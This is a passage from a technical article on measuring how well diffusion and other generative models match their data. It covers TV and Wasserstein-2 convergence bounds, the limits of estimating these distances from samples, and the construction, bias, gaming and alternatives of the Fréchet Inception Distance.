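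| W2 accuracy, as a share of the norm | d/ε² | √d/ε | √d/ε^(2/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (ε = 4.4) | 10,000 | 100 | 160 |
| 0.1% (ε = 0.44) | 1 million | 1,000 | 760 |
| 0.01% (ε = 0.044) | 100 million | 10,000 | 3,500 |

The better sampler has an advantage only when ε is below 1. More importantly, these counts leave out constants that depend exponentially on how far the density is from log-concave, as in the example with two clusters. Zhang and colleagues list a polynomial dependence as a goal for future work.

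Stéphanovitch (2026), in *Lipschitz regularity in Flow Matching and Diffusion Models*, obtains a bound of √d/ε steps, with the score error measured on noised data. Stéphanovitch proves that the true score is regular enough and assumes this regularity only for the learned score. The constants are still exponential in the weak log-concavity parameters, but they don't grow with the size of the region where the data lie.

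The theorem also covers flow matching, which is closely related to diffusion. Flow matching connects noise samples to data points with paths and trains a network to predict the direction of travel at each position. The sampler then follows the predicted directions from noise to data.

Gentiloni Silveri, Durmus and Conforti (2026), in *Diffusion Flow Matching*, study a version whose paths include random noise. It can start from exactly the right distribution, so it has no starting error. With early stopping, and with noise and data paired at random, the data need only have finite eighth moments. They bound the KL between the output and slightly noised data, then convert it into a form of W2 that counts any squared distance above 1 as 1. This is close to the combined guarantee, because a rare sample adds only its probability, however far off it is. The guarantee under this weak condition needs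 many more steps, since d³ is about 10¹⁶ for a 256 × 256 colour image.

Researchers often prefer W2 because it stays meaningful for data on thin surfaces and is connected to FID. But the W2 theorems with the fastest rates in the table require the data to have a density, which rules out thin surfaces. Zhang and colleagues leave surfaces to future work. Beyler and Bach cover any bounded data if the sampler stops early, but only with their exponential constants.

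The best result for low-dimensional data measures error in TV. Liang, Huang and Chen (2025), in *Low-dimensional adaptation of diffusion models*, define the intrinsic dimension k through the number of small balls needed to cover the data. For a k-dimensional surface, this number grows roughly as the k-th power of one over the radius. They cite an estimate that ImageNet photos with d = 150,528 values have an intrinsic dimension of at most 43. For a TV error of ε = 0.1, the earlier rate of d/ε gives 1.5 million steps, and their rate of k/ε gives at most 430. The sampler doesn't need k or the surface as an input.

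Liang and colleagues require only a small average score error for the standard random sampler. For the deterministic sampler, which adds no new noise, they also require the derivatives of the learned score to be accurate.

The introduction describes closeness to the target distribution, but the theorem compares the output with the data after one tiny noising step. If the data lie on a lower-dimensional surface, the TV between the output and the original data can still be 1. The noise in that step has variance N^(−c), where N is the number of steps and c is a constant that must be large enough. If c is 4 and N is 1,000, the standard deviation is one millionth, which moves an image by about 0.0004. The theorem therefore combines the two distances, because it bounds the TV between the output and a distribution that is very close to the data in W2.

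The full bound on TV is a constant times k (log N)³/N. Even if the constant is 1, bringing this bound down to 0.1 with k = 43 takes about 1.2 million steps, compared with 430 without the logarithmic factor.

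## Can either distance be estimated from samples?

Developers have only a finite set of real examples from the data distribution P, and they usually know the model distribution Q only through samples too. For continuous data, they can use samples to prove that TV is large but never that it is small. An estimate of W2 approaches the true value as the number of samples grows, but in high dimensions an accurate estimate requires far too many samples.

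### Why samples can't show that TV is small

The simplest estimate replaces each distribution with its samples, giving each of n samples a probability of 1/n. For continuous data, this estimate of TV is always 1, even if P and Q are identical, because two independent sets of samples have no point in common.

Samples give accurate probabilities for simple events. For data on a line, the Glivenko–Cantelli theorem guarantees that the largest error over all events of the form "x is at most t" shrinks to zero as the number of samples n grows, whatever the distribution. *Glivenko-Cantelli for f-divergence* (2025) extends this to versions of KL and related divergences that use only events of that form. Neither result covers TV, which allows every event, including "x is one of the n samples".

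Luc Devroye and László Györfi proved in 1990 that no estimator works for every distribution. Their *Distribution and Density Estimation* (2002) gives the proof. Their example is a random number written with only the digits 0 and 1. Each digit has a hidden switch that either fixes it at 0 or lets it be 0 or 1 with equal probability.

The event "digit k is 0" therefore has probability 1 or ½, so an estimate within less than ¼ of the truth in TV would determine every switch. But a digit whose switch is on is 0 in all n samples with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and since there are infinitely many digits, this happens for infinitely many of them. The estimator has to guess those switches and is certain to get some wrong.

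If P has a density, Devroye and Györfi show that a histogram converges to P in TV, provided that its cells shrink and their number grows more slowly than the number of samples. But *Consistent Density Estimation Under Discrete Mixture Models* (2021) notes that for any estimator and any rate, however slow, some density makes the estimator converge more slowly still. In 64 dimensions, even cutting each axis in half creates 2⁶⁴ cells, so the histogram would need far more than 10¹⁹ samples.

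A developer may need only the number TV(P, Q), not P itself, but samples can't provide that either. Suppose a model stores a hidden list of a trillion images drawn from P and outputs one of them at random. Its TV is 1, because its images are always on the list, while a new image drawn from P has probability 0 of being on it. But unless an image repeats, the model's samples follow exactly the same distribution as real ones, so no test based only on samples can tell this model from a perfect one. In 50,000 samples, the chance of a repeat is about one in 800.

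### Classifier tests

Samples can still give a lower bound on TV. We train a classifier on some of the real and generated samples and measure its accuracy a on the rest. Since no detector's accuracy can exceed (1 + TV)/2,

TV ≥ 2a − 1.

A classifier accuracy of 60% shows that TV is at least 0.2, apart from sampling error. With 10,000 test samples, the standard error is about half a percentage point for the accuracy and 0.01 for the bound. An accuracy of 50% gives a bound of 0, which holds for any two distributions.

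A weak classifier can make a poor model look perfect. In *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models*, Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues (2024) fitted a single Gaussian to data from a mixture of Gaussians. The best possible classifier is right 65% of the time, so the TV is 0.3. Neural networks with too few training samples or too few hidden units were right only about 50% of the time, which would imply a TV of about 0. Bischoff and colleagues warn that a developer can get a flattering result by not working hard on the classifier.

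A strong classifier can have the opposite problem. Bischoff and colleagues modelled handwritten 1s with a single Gaussian and with a mixture of 20 Gaussians. The mixture's digits looked better, but a classifier separated both sets from the real digits with 100% accuracy. Both models have a TV of almost 1 from the data, so the test couldn't rank them.

### Data with finitely many outcomes

TV is easier to estimate if there are only K possible outcomes. Suppose we know P exactly and want to decide whether Q equals P or differs from it by at least some fixed TV. The number of samples from Q we need grows as √K, which is the main result on testing cited in *Categorical Generative Model Evaluation via Synthetic Distribution Coarsening* (Regol and Coates, 2024).

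The number of samples needed grows as the square root of the number of outcomes because the test relies on repeats. If P is uniform over K outcomes and Q is uniform over a hidden half of them, their TV is ½. A single sample can't distinguish P from Q, because without knowing which half was chosen, every outcome is equally likely under both. But n samples from P contain about n²/(2K) repeated pairs, and n samples from Q contain twice as many. With a trillion outcomes, five million samples give about 12 repeats under P and 25 under Q, which is enough to tell them apart most of the time. If P is also unknown, as it is for real data, the number of samples needed grows faster, as K^(2/3).

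Estimating TV is harder than testing whether P and Q are equal. Regol and Coates show that if we know P and compare it with the frequencies in m samples from Q, the error is at most ε with high confidence once m reaches about K/ε², where K is the number of possible outcomes. For 1,000 outcomes and an error of 0.05, that is 400,000 samples.

None of this is feasible for long texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible passages of 1,000 tokens, and even the square root of that number has more than 2,300 digits. Regol and Coates therefore merge the outcomes into a few bins. With eight bins and 100,000 samples, the error in estimating the binned TV is at most 0.009 with 95% confidence. Merging can't increase TV, so the result is again only a lower bound. Ranking two models by binned TV can also put them in the wrong order if one model's errors cancel within the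 bins.

If the possible outcomes form an infinite list, such as passages of any length, the sample frequencies still converge to P in TV, as Berend (2012) discusses in *On the Convergence of the Empirical Distribution*. But no fixed number of samples guarantees a given accuracy for every P. In *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support*, Cohen, Kontorovich and Wolfer (2020) instead calculate an error bound from the sample itself, using the square of the sum of the square roots of the frequencies. When no passage appears twice in a sample of n, this quantity takes its largest possible value, n, and the bound is uninformative.

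### The plug-in estimate of W2

To estimate W2, we can pair n real samples with n generated ones to minimize the sum of squared distances within pairs, and then take the root-mean-square of those distances. The result, called the plug-in estimate, is the W2 distance between the two sets of samples.

For bounded data in d dimensions, with d above 4, the error of the Wasserstein-2 estimate from n samples shrinks like n^(−1/d), because the samples have to be close to all of P's mass. Balls of radius r around the n samples cover a volume of at most a constant times n × r^d, so most of the mass lies farther than r from every sample unless r is at least about n^(−1/d).

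The table shows n^(−1/d), ignoring constants. For d = 64, halving the error takes 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, times as many samples, because (2⁶⁴n)^(−1/64) is half of n^(−1/64). Doubling the number of samples reduces the error by only about 1%.

| Samples n | d = 8 | d = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| 1 million | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| 1 billion | 0.075 | 0.72 |
| 1 trillion | 0.032 | 0.65 |

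The error is mostly an overestimate, so averaging several runs doesn't remove it. Suppose P and Q are both the standard Gaussian in 64 dimensions, and we have 10,000 samples from each. The true W2 is 0. The average squared norm is 64 in each set, so the average squared distance between paired samples is 128 minus twice their average inner product. For a typical sample, the largest inner product with any of the 10,000 samples in the other set is only about 31. The average squared distance is therefore at least about 66, and the estimated W2, its square root, is at least about 8.1.

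A broken model that always outputs the zero vector has an estimated W2 of 8.0, which is lower than the perfect model's estimate and so wrongly ranks the broken model as better. Stanczuk and colleagues found the same effect with batches of celebrity photos.

### What low dimension and smoothness change

The relevant dimension is the data's intrinsic dimension k, that of the surface they lie on. Weed and Bach (2019) proved that the plug-in estimate, which doesn't require knowing k, converges at roughly n^(−1/k). For data on a 10-dimensional surface, halving the error takes 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as many samples. For ImageNet photos, whose intrinsic dimension is up to 43 by one estimate, it could still take 2⁴³, or about 9 trillion, times as many.

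A smooth density helps too, but only if the estimator uses the smoothness. Niles-Weed and Berthet (2019), in *Minimax estimation of smooth densities in Wasserstein distance*, fit a smooth density to the samples instead of using the samples directly. If P has a density with s derivatives on a bounded region and that density never falls below some positive level, the W2 between their estimate and P shrinks like

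n^(−(1+s)/(d+2s)),

and no estimator has a better exponent. They also prove that the problem is harder if the density can fall to zero. For W2, the error then shrinks no faster than n^(−(1+s/2)/(d+s)) when d is large.

| Derivatives s | Samples needed to halve the error, density bounded below | Same, density can reach zero (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2⁶⁴ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁹ times as many | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
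| 1 | 8.6 billion | 11 trillion |
| 2 | 6.7 million | 8.6 billion |
| 4 | 22,000 | 6.7 million |
| 10 | 200 | 5,200 |

All rows are for d = 64. Empty regions between clusters make W2 harder to estimate for the same reason that separate clusters of cats and dogs made it hard to bound with KL. With n samples, we can estimate each cluster's share of the data only to within about 1/√n. If the clusters are a distance r apart, that error causes a W2 error of about r/n^(1/4), however smooth each cluster is.

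Photographs may not fit either column well, because under the manifold hypothesis their distribution has no density in pixel space. The constants also depend on the dimension, in a way that Niles-Weed and Berthet don't work out.

### Estimating the distance without estimating P

In the worst case, estimating W2 is not much easier than estimating the whole distribution, even though W2 is a single number. Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2022), in *Estimation of Wasserstein distances in the Spiked Transport Model*, proved that no estimator can guarantee an error below a constant times (n log n)^(−1/d). The plug-in estimate's error rate of n^(−1/d) is therefore close to optimal.

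That left a logarithmic gap. Churilov, in *Exact Fixed-Dimensional Minimax Theory for Wasserstein Distance Estimation*, presents a proof that closes it by showing that the exact rate is (n log n)^(−1/d). The best estimator would then do as well with n samples as the plug-in estimate does with about n log n. Other recent papers don't yet present the question as settled. *Critical-Grid Debiasing and Transport Certificates for Supercritical Minimax Wasserstein Distance Estimation* (2026) only reduces the general case to a finite optimisation problem, and Kato and Wang (2026), in *Minimax rates for estimating optimal transport distances with vanishing separation*, still describe the known rates as matching up to logarithmic factors. The logarithm makes little practical difference, changing the error by about 4% in 64 dimensions with a million samples.

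Kato and Wang's own result matters more in practice. If the true W2 is at least δ, the error of the plug-in estimate is at most a constant times n^(−2/d)/δ. For a fixed δ and d = 64, halving this bound takes 2³², or about 4 billion, times as many samples, compared with 2⁶⁴ times as many at a rate of n^(−1/d).

The Gaussian example shows why large distances are easier to estimate. Shifting the model by 20 adds 20² to the average squared distance of every possible pairing, apart from a small sampling error. The estimate becomes about √(400 + 66) ≈ 21.6, so the error is less than 2. With the same 10,000 samples, the estimate was at least 8.1 when the true distance was 0. Plug-in estimates can therefore be used to detect a bad model, but they are much less useful for comparing two good ones.

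### Sliced, smoothed and kernel distances

Several substitutes avoid the slow rate by measuring something easier.

The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both sets of samples onto many random lines and averages the Wasserstein distances between the projections. On a line, sorting finds the best pairing in about n log n operations, while Bischoff and colleagues give n³ for an exact pairing in the original space. *Minimax Rates for Estimating Powered Sliced Wasserstein Functionals* (2026) proves that plug-in estimates of the sliced distance, raised to the power that defines it, have the best possible rate except in one borderline case. For squared sliced W2, that case is data with finite moments only up to the fourth. If higher moments are also finite, the error falls like 1/√n in any dimension.

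The sliced distance never exceeds W2 and is zero only if P = Q, but it shrinks differences that exist in only a few directions. Suppose Q is P shifted by a length of 1 in d dimensions. W2 is then 1, while the sliced distance is 1/√d, the root-mean-square length of the shift when projected onto a random line. In 1,000 dimensions, that is about 0.03. Niles-Weed and Rigollet instead study distributions that differ only within a low-dimensional subspace, and show that an estimator can use this structure to avoid the slow rate.

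The smoothed Wasserstein distance is the Wasserstein distance between two distributions after adding the same Gaussian noise to both. Sadhu, Goldfeld and Kato (2021) study the W1 version in *Limit Distribution Theory for the Smooth 1-Wasserstein Distance with Applications*. Its estimation error from n samples falls like 1/√n in any dimension. Goldfeld and Kato (2020) report the same rate for smoothed TV in *Limit Distributions for Smooth Total Variation and χ²-Divergence in High Dimensions*.

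Smoothing moves the dependence on dimension from the convergence rate into the constant. Goldfeld and Kato's bound on the smoothed TV contains the term 8^(d/2), which is about 8 × 10²⁸ for d = 64. Adding more noise makes the estimate more accurate but removes detail. Chen and Niles-Weed's limits imply that eventually only differences in the means and other low-order moments remain.

Kernel distances compare average similarities. The most common is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), whose square is

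MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y),

where x and x′ are independent draws from P, y and y′ are independent draws from Q, and k is a similarity score. The usual choice is k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2σ²)). With this kernel, MMD is zero only if P = Q. It is also an ordinary squared-difference comparison of the two densities after adding noise of standard deviation σ/√2 to each, so it too ignores detail much finer than σ. Its estimate is simple and unbiased, unlike that of the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), and its error falls like 1/√n.

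MMD is close to zero for almost any model if σ is too small or too large. Two draws from a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions are about 45 apart, so with σ = 1 their similarity is around e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. With a very large σ, the similarity between any two samples is close to 1. A common choice for σ is the median distance between samples.

Bischoff and colleagues compared three of these methods on standard Gaussians with between 5 and 1,000 dimensions. The model differed from the data only by a shift of 1 in the first dimension, so the true TV is 0.38 and the true W2 is 1 in every case. With 10,000 samples, the classifier test consistently distinguished the model from the data as the dimension grew, but the sliced distance and MMD (with the same σ throughout) did not.

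### Critic networks

If a Wasserstein GAN's critic is 1-Lipschitz, the difference between its average outputs on fresh real and generated samples is a lower bound on W1, and so on W2, apart from sampling error. As with a classifier test, how tight the bound is depends on the network.

In practice, the critic's slope isn't known. A linear critic with weights between −0.01 and 0.01 has a slope of at most 0.01 on a single input, but up to 4.4 on the 196,608 values of a 256 × 256 colour image. Adding layers also changes the limit, so the size of the critic's loss depends on the network's architecture. A slope penalty acts only at the points where training applies it, so the critic can be steeper elsewhere and its estimate can exceed W1.

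Stanczuk and colleagues got blurry faces when they estimated W1 more accurately, which suggests that a good critic doesn't need to approximate the distance. A falling critic loss may therefore track better pictures without measuring W1. Even the exact W1 between two batches would still have the n^(−1/d) error as an estimate of the W1 between P and Q.

For W2, a single critic isn't enough. Niles-Weed and Berthet point out that only W1, among the Wasserstein distances, is the largest gap in averages over a fixed set of functions. W2² is instead the largest possible value of

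E f(x) + E g(y),

over pairs of functions with f(x) + g(y) ≤ ‖x − y‖² for all x and y. A developer would have to train two networks and enforce this condition at every pair of points.

### Models that memorise their training data

If the data are continuous, a model that returns a random training example has a TV of 1 from the data distribution P, however large the training set. Its W2 from P shrinks as the training set grows. For data uniform between 0 and 1, the root-mean-square W2 with n training examples is √(1/(6n)), which is 0.041 for 100 examples and 0.0041 for 10,000. For images, W2 shrinks much more slowly.

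Copying a large training set therefore gives a low W2 when the data is simple. It also gives a low TV if there are few possible outcomes. In the example with black, grey and white pixels, a model that copies 10,000 training pixels has a TV of about 0.005.

Comparing a model with its own training set rewards copying. In the 64-dimensional Gaussian example, a model that reproduces the 10,000 training samples has a W2 of 0 from them, while a perfect model has an estimated W2 of at least 8.1. Using a held-out test set removes this advantage but doesn't reveal the copying. The training and test examples are independent samples from the same distribution, so the copies are as close to the test set as a perfect model's samples are.

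A classifier can detect the copies if it is trained on enough of them. Suppose the generator copies from a training set of 50,000 images, and the classifier memorises every generated image it is trained on. After 5,000 generated images, it recognises about 10% of new ones, which proves that TV is at least about 0.1. After 50,000 it recognises 63%, and after 500,000 nearly all of them.

A more direct check is to measure the distance from each generated sample to its nearest training example, then do the same for held-out real samples. If the generated samples are much closer, the model is copying. This requires the training data, which outside evaluators often lack.

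A model that can calculate probabilities can also be tested by its average log-density on held-out data. A model that only copies its training data gives held-out data zero density and fails this test, but the test can miss other severe faults. Regol and Coates cite a model that matches the true distribution except that nearly all of its output is replaced with noise. If 99% of the samples are noise, the average log-density falls by at most log 100, or about 4.6 nats, which is tiny for an image whose log-density runs to thousands of nats. Yet the model's TV from the data is about 0.99.

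## What does the Fréchet Inception Distance measure?

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is the standard score for image generators, and lower values are better. A pretrained network turns each image into a feature vector, and FID compares the means and covariances of the real and generated vectors. It is the squared W2 distance between Gaussians fitted to the two sets of vectors, so it can be zero even when the real and generated images are very different.

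### How to calculate FID

Martin Heusel and colleagues introduced FID in 2017. The calculation has three steps.

1. Inception-v3, a network trained to classify photos, turns each image into a vector of 2,048 numbers, taken from just before the layer that picks a class.
2. We calculate the mean μ_P and covariance matrix Σ_P of the real images' vectors, and the mean μ_Q and covariance matrix Σ_Q of the generated images' vectors.
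3. We calculate the squared W2 between the Gaussians N(μ_P, Σ_P) and N(μ_Q, Σ_Q).

The last step has an exact formula:

FD = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² + Tr( Σ_P + Σ_Q − 2 (Σ_P^½ Σ_Q Σ_P^½)^½ )

where Tr adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. For a single feature, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the two covariances have the same axes, the second term is the sum of those squared differences in standard deviation over all the axes.

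Applying the same formula to another network's features gives a Fréchet distance (FD), but not an FID. Researchers use such distances for video, audio and protein structures.

FID is a squared distance, so an FID of 4 means a W2 of 2 between the Gaussians. For scale, measurements in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (Lee and Pak, 2026) imply that a typical feature vector in COCO, a collection of everyday photos, is about 14 from its 80th nearest neighbour.

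### Gelbrich's bound

FD is never larger than the squared W2 between the real and generated feature vectors. Matthias Gelbrich proved this in 1990. For any coupling of x and y,

E‖x − y‖² = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² + Tr Σ_P + Tr Σ_Q − 2 Tr C

where C is the covariance between x and y. The coupling affects the cost only through C. Two Gaussians have a coupling for every C that is consistent with Σ_P and Σ_Q, whereas other distributions with the same covariances may have couplings for only some of them. The Gaussians' cheapest coupling therefore costs no more than anyone else's. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) describes FD in this way, as the solution of a transport problem that fixes only the means and second moments.

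*Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport* (2020) notes that FD equals the squared W2 for Gaussians, and for other elliptical distributions if both have the same type of density. Real features probably don't meet either condition. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, cite evidence that Inception features of standard datasets fail normality tests.

An earlier section compared a fair coin with values −1 and 1 to the standard normal distribution. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, so the FD between them is 0, although their W2 is 0.64 and their TV is 1.

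*MIND* (Berthet, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to construct such a pair for any distribution of features. Let S be the sum of the variances along the principal axes of the features' covariance matrix. The second distribution has two points on each axis, at a distance √S on either side of the mean, and each point has probability λ/(2S), where λ is the variance along its axis. It has the same mean and covariance as the original, so the FD between them is 0.

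If the original is a standard Gaussian in 2,048 dimensions, this construction gives 4,096 equally likely points. The squared W2 between the two distributions is over 3,700, close to the 4,096 we would get by pairing their samples at random. So a generator that can produce only 4,096 different images could have an FID of zero.

Berthet and colleagues tried to build such a set of images. They started with 4,096 copies of one image and adjusted the pixels of each copy to bring its feature vector close to one of the 4,096 points. FID fell to 11% of its starting value, with no visible change to the images.

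### Why use Gaussians at all?

Estimating the true W2 between feature vectors would take far too many samples. In the previous section's 64-dimensional Gaussian example, the estimated W2 ranked a perfect model below a broken one that always outputs zero. From the same samples, the estimated FD is about 0.2 for the perfect model and 64 for the broken one.

FD is still too high when there are few samples, because random errors in the estimated covariance add to the distance. This happens even if the features are standard Gaussian in 2,048 dimensions and we know the real mean and covariance exactly.

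| Generated samples | Average estimated FD of a perfect model |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 222 |
| 10,000 | 108 |
| 50,000 | 21 |

The true FD is 0 in every row. The numbers would differ for real images because Inception features have a different scale, but the bias is also roughly inversely proportional to the number of samples there.

The bias also depends on the model, as Min Jin Chong and David Forsyth showed in 2020. With 5,000 samples in this example, a model whose standard deviation is 5% too small gets an average FD of about 216, lower (better) than the perfect model's 222. FIDs are comparable only when computed from the same number of samples, and even then a small difference may come from the bias.

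### Do theorems about W2 apply to FID?

In their tutorial on diffusion models, Tang and Zhao say that convergence in W2 matters partly because FID is based on the Wasserstein distance. Convergence in W2 does imply that FID goes to zero, but the converse is false.

Suppose the feature map is L-Lipschitz, so that the feature vectors of two images are at most L times as far apart as the images. If we pass both images in each pair of the best coupling through the network, we get a coupling of the feature vectors. Its average squared distance is at most L² times the squared W2 between the images. Gelbrich's bound then gives

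FD ≤ L² × W2².

A W2 bound on images is therefore also a bound on FID, but L may be very large. In the experiment by Berthet and colleagues, invisible changes to the pixels moved the feature vectors far enough to remove most of the FID, which suggests that L is very large. If changing every value of a 256 × 256 colour image by 1/255, a distance of 1.7, could move its feature vector by 14, L would be at least 8. Stopping a diffusion sampler while noise of standard deviation 0.01 remains can add 4.4 to W2, and the bound would then allow an FID of more than 1,200. Good image generators have an FID of about 1 or 2.

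FD can be zero even when W2 isn't. A lower FID also doesn't guarantee better images. In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) froze a generator and trained a single noise pattern to add to all its images, solely to reduce FID. The noise was clearly visible, but FID fell from 3.31 to 2.56.

TV bounds can also give FD bounds. By the data processing inequality, the TV between the feature vectors is at most the TV between the images. If no two feature vectors are more than D apart, then

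FD ≤ D² × TV.

Such a D always exists for images, because pixel values have a fixed range and the network is continuous. But D may be large. Even with D = 30, a TV of 0.01 guarantees only that FD is at most 9.

The combined guarantee from the section on diffusion proofs also bounds FD. If the model is within TV distance ε of a distribution that is within W2 distance δ of the data, then FD is at most (D√ε + Lδ)². FID is therefore a weak reason to prefer W2 proofs, because a guarantee in either distance also bounds FID, and in both cases the constant may be too large for the bound to be useful.

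### Training a generator to minimise FD

For years, researchers chose models by their FID but rarely trained on it directly. The formula is differentiable, but a reliable estimate takes tens of thousands of images, and a training step usually has about a thousand at most. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) solves this by keeping running averages of the generated features' means and second moments. Each training step adds a new batch to the averages and computes gradients only through that batch.

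For a small generator with an FID of 3.31, training on the FD of each batch alone worsened FID to 3.84, while training with running averages lowered it to 0.81.

Their best models reached an FID of 0.72 on ImageNet, producing each image in a single pass through the network. A set of 50,000 real validation photos has an FID of 1.68 rather than zero because the reference statistics come from the training photos. So the generated images match the training photos' feature means and covariances more closely than the validation photos do.

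People could still tell the generated images from real photos. Yang and colleagues showed 17 participants pairs of image grids and asked which had higher visual fidelity, collecting 2,929 votes. Participants preferred the real photos to the images from every generator tested. They also preferred images from the generators trained on FD to images from the same generators before that training, so the training improved the pictures.

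To find what FID was missing, Yang and colleagues calculated FD with six networks: Inception, ConvNeXt-v2, DINOv2, MAE, SigLIP2 and CLIP. Some of these networks learned from labelled photos, some from unlabelled photos and some from photos with captions. The raw values aren't comparable across networks, since the validation photos have an FD of 0.04 with MAE and 57 with ConvNeXt-v2. They therefore divided each generator's FD with each network by that of the validation photos and averaged the six ratios, so the validation photos themselves score 1.

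The table shows results for two large generators, pMF-H and JiT-H. "Three networks" means SigLIP2, Inception and MAE.

| Images | FID | Average ratio over six networks |
|---|---|---|
| Real validation photos | 1.68 | 1.00 |
| pMF-H, original | 2.29 | 6.87 |
| pMF-H, trained on Inception FD | 0.72 | 4.86 |
| pMF-H, trained on FD from three networks | 0.77 | 1.89 |
| JiT-H, original (many steps per image) | 1.97 | 7.66 |
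| JiT-H, trained on Inception FD | 0.72 | 10.18 |
| JiT-H, trained on FD from three networks | 0.75 | 2.65 |

Training JiT-H on Inception features alone cut its FID by more than half but made its six-network ratio worse. Training it on features from three networks gave almost the same FID and a far better ratio. Yang and colleagues also deliberately trained a smaller generator too aggressively on Inception-based scores. It still had a respectable FID of 2.09, but its images had obvious artefacts and unnatural colours, and its ratio was 50.66.

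Yang and colleagues say that a ratio of 2 means the images are "perceptually twice as far" from the training set as validation photos are. But FD is a squared distance, so the corresponding W2 is only 1.4 times as large, and it may not match human perception. The average ratio can also hide large differences between encoders. For the best pMF-H model, whose training used MAE but not CLIP, the ratio is 0.35 with MAE and 5.77 with CLIP.

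### When better samples have a worse FID

A diffusion model can produce better-looking images yet get a worse FID. Lee and Pak generated images from captions with Stable Diffusion 1.5, using between 15 and 50 denoising steps. They rated the images with ImageReward, a network trained to predict which images people prefer. More steps generally improved the ratings. FID also improved when the reference set was FFHQ or CelebA-HQ, which are both collections of faces. But it got worse with COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet, and hardly changed with MJHQ-30K, a collection of highly stylised images.

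Lee and Pak link FID's response to more steps with how tightly a reference set's feature vectors cluster. Differences in clustering explained 71% of the variation in that response. With only six reference sets, this evidence is suggestive at best. MJHQ-30K also doesn't fit the pattern well, because its vectors are less tightly clustered than COCO's.

Lee and Kim found a more specific cause by splitting FD into parts. The best plan between two Gaussians moves each point x to

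T(x) = μ_Q + A(x − μ_P)

for a matrix A that depends on the two covariances. FD is the average of ‖x − T(x)‖². By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of a movement is the sum of its squared components along any set of perpendicular axes. FD therefore splits exactly into one share per axis. Lee and Kim choose the axes so that the first has the largest possible share, the next has the largest possible share of the remainder, and so on.

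For Stable Diffusion with 50 steps on COCO, FID was 14.6, and the first of the 2,048 axes accounted for 24% of it. To interpret this axis, Lee and Kim used CLIP, a network that matches images with text, to rank the COCO photos on 24 concepts, such as brightness and simplicity of composition (a single clean subject rather than a cluttered scene). For each concept, they subtracted the average Inception features of the bottom tenth of photos from those of the top tenth. The axis corresponded mostly to simplicity of composition. Stable Diffusion's images tend to show one clear subject and be less cluttered than COCO photos.

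As the number of steps rose from 15 to 50, this one axis accounted for 66% of the increase in FID. The generated images became simpler in composition, which moved them further from COCO. The images moved in a similar direction in all six comparisons, but for the two face collections this brought them closer to the reference images.

The label "simplicity of composition" is approximate, because the axis is almost exactly the direction from the average real feature vector to the average generated one and so includes every difference between those averages. When Lee and Kim measured the simplicity direction by itself, it accounted for 39% of the increase.

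This is consistent with the convergence theorems, because more steps bring a sampler closer to the distribution that its network and settings define. These samplers used strong guidance, which reduces variety, and Stable Diffusion was trained on a much broader collection of images than COCO. A more accurate sampler can therefore end up farther from COCO.

Lee and Kim used the same method to re-examine an explanation for a poor score on Protein FID, a version of FD for generated protein structures. Its inventors had attributed one generator's poor score partly to a lack of beta sheets, a common structural element. Using a newer generator, Lee and Kim found that the difference between helices and sheets accounted for only 5.5% of the distance, while a single axis for overly regular structures accounted for 66%.

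### Alternatives to FID

The simplest change is to use a different network. DINOv2, for example, learned from unlabelled images, while Inception learned to sort photos into ImageNet's classes. But Lee and Pak found the same dependence on the reference set with DINOv2 features, and Lee and Kim found that the largest axis still represented simplicity of composition.

A new network helps most when it detects a known fault that the old one misses. The usual FD for video relies on I3D, a network trained to recognise actions, and hardly changes when a video flickers. Lee and Kim blurred real clips, varying the blur from frame to frame. With I3D, the ten main axes for flicker accounted for 27% of the distance from the original clips. With VideoMAE-v2, a more recent network, they accounted for 61%. Every network still misses some faults. When Yang and colleagues trained a generator on DINOv2 features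 alone, its DINOv2 ratio fell from 10.1 to 2.1, but its MAE ratio was still 10.9.

Another option is to keep the features but replace the Gaussian formula with a kernel distance such as MMD, which avoids both the Gaussian assumption and the bias. However, Lee and Pak found the same pattern with the Kernel Inception Distance, a popular version of MMD. In the moment-matching attack by Berthet and colleagues, MMD fell to 12% of its starting value, almost as far as FID.

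Berthet and colleagues propose the Monge Inception Distance (MIND), which is the squared sliced W2 between the feature vectors, multiplied by three times the number of features. Unlike FID, it is zero only if the two distributions of feature vectors are identical. MIND distinguished generated images from real ones with 5,000 samples, whereas FID needed more than 10,000. It was also over 100 times faster to compute, and it fell only to 31% in the attack.

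MIND can't detect differences that its feature network doesn't capture, and its values aren't estimates of the ordinary squared W2. If the generated features differ from the data's only by a shift of distance δ, FD is δ² but MIND is 3δ². Berthet and colleagues chose MIND's multiplier to make its values similar to FID's on one dataset.

Averaging over several networks, as Yang and colleagues do, makes the score harder to game, but someone still has to choose the networks and their weights. The average also still uses the Gaussian formula, so it is still biased when there are few samples. Yang and colleagues suspect that all six of their networks miss some visible flaws.

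Gao and colleagues train the feature network to maximize the FD between real and generated images while training the generator to minimize it. This is like a Wasserstein GAN, except that the network learns which features to compare instead of giving each image a score. Multiplying all the features by 10 would make FD 100 times larger, so the method rescales the features to give the real images a standard mean and covariance. Without this step, training failed, and FID rose to 10.69.

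Adding the learned features to the three-network training improved a small JiT generator's FID from 1.00 to 0.79. Its average ratio over three networks not used in training (ConvNeXt-v2, DINOv2 and CLIP) fell from 8.45 to 6.03, so the gains weren't limited to the networks it trained on. But even the best model in the study had a ratio of 2.50 on those three networks, compared with 1 for real photos. The method also can't replace FID as a published score, because the feature network is different for every generator.

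### The case for keeping FID

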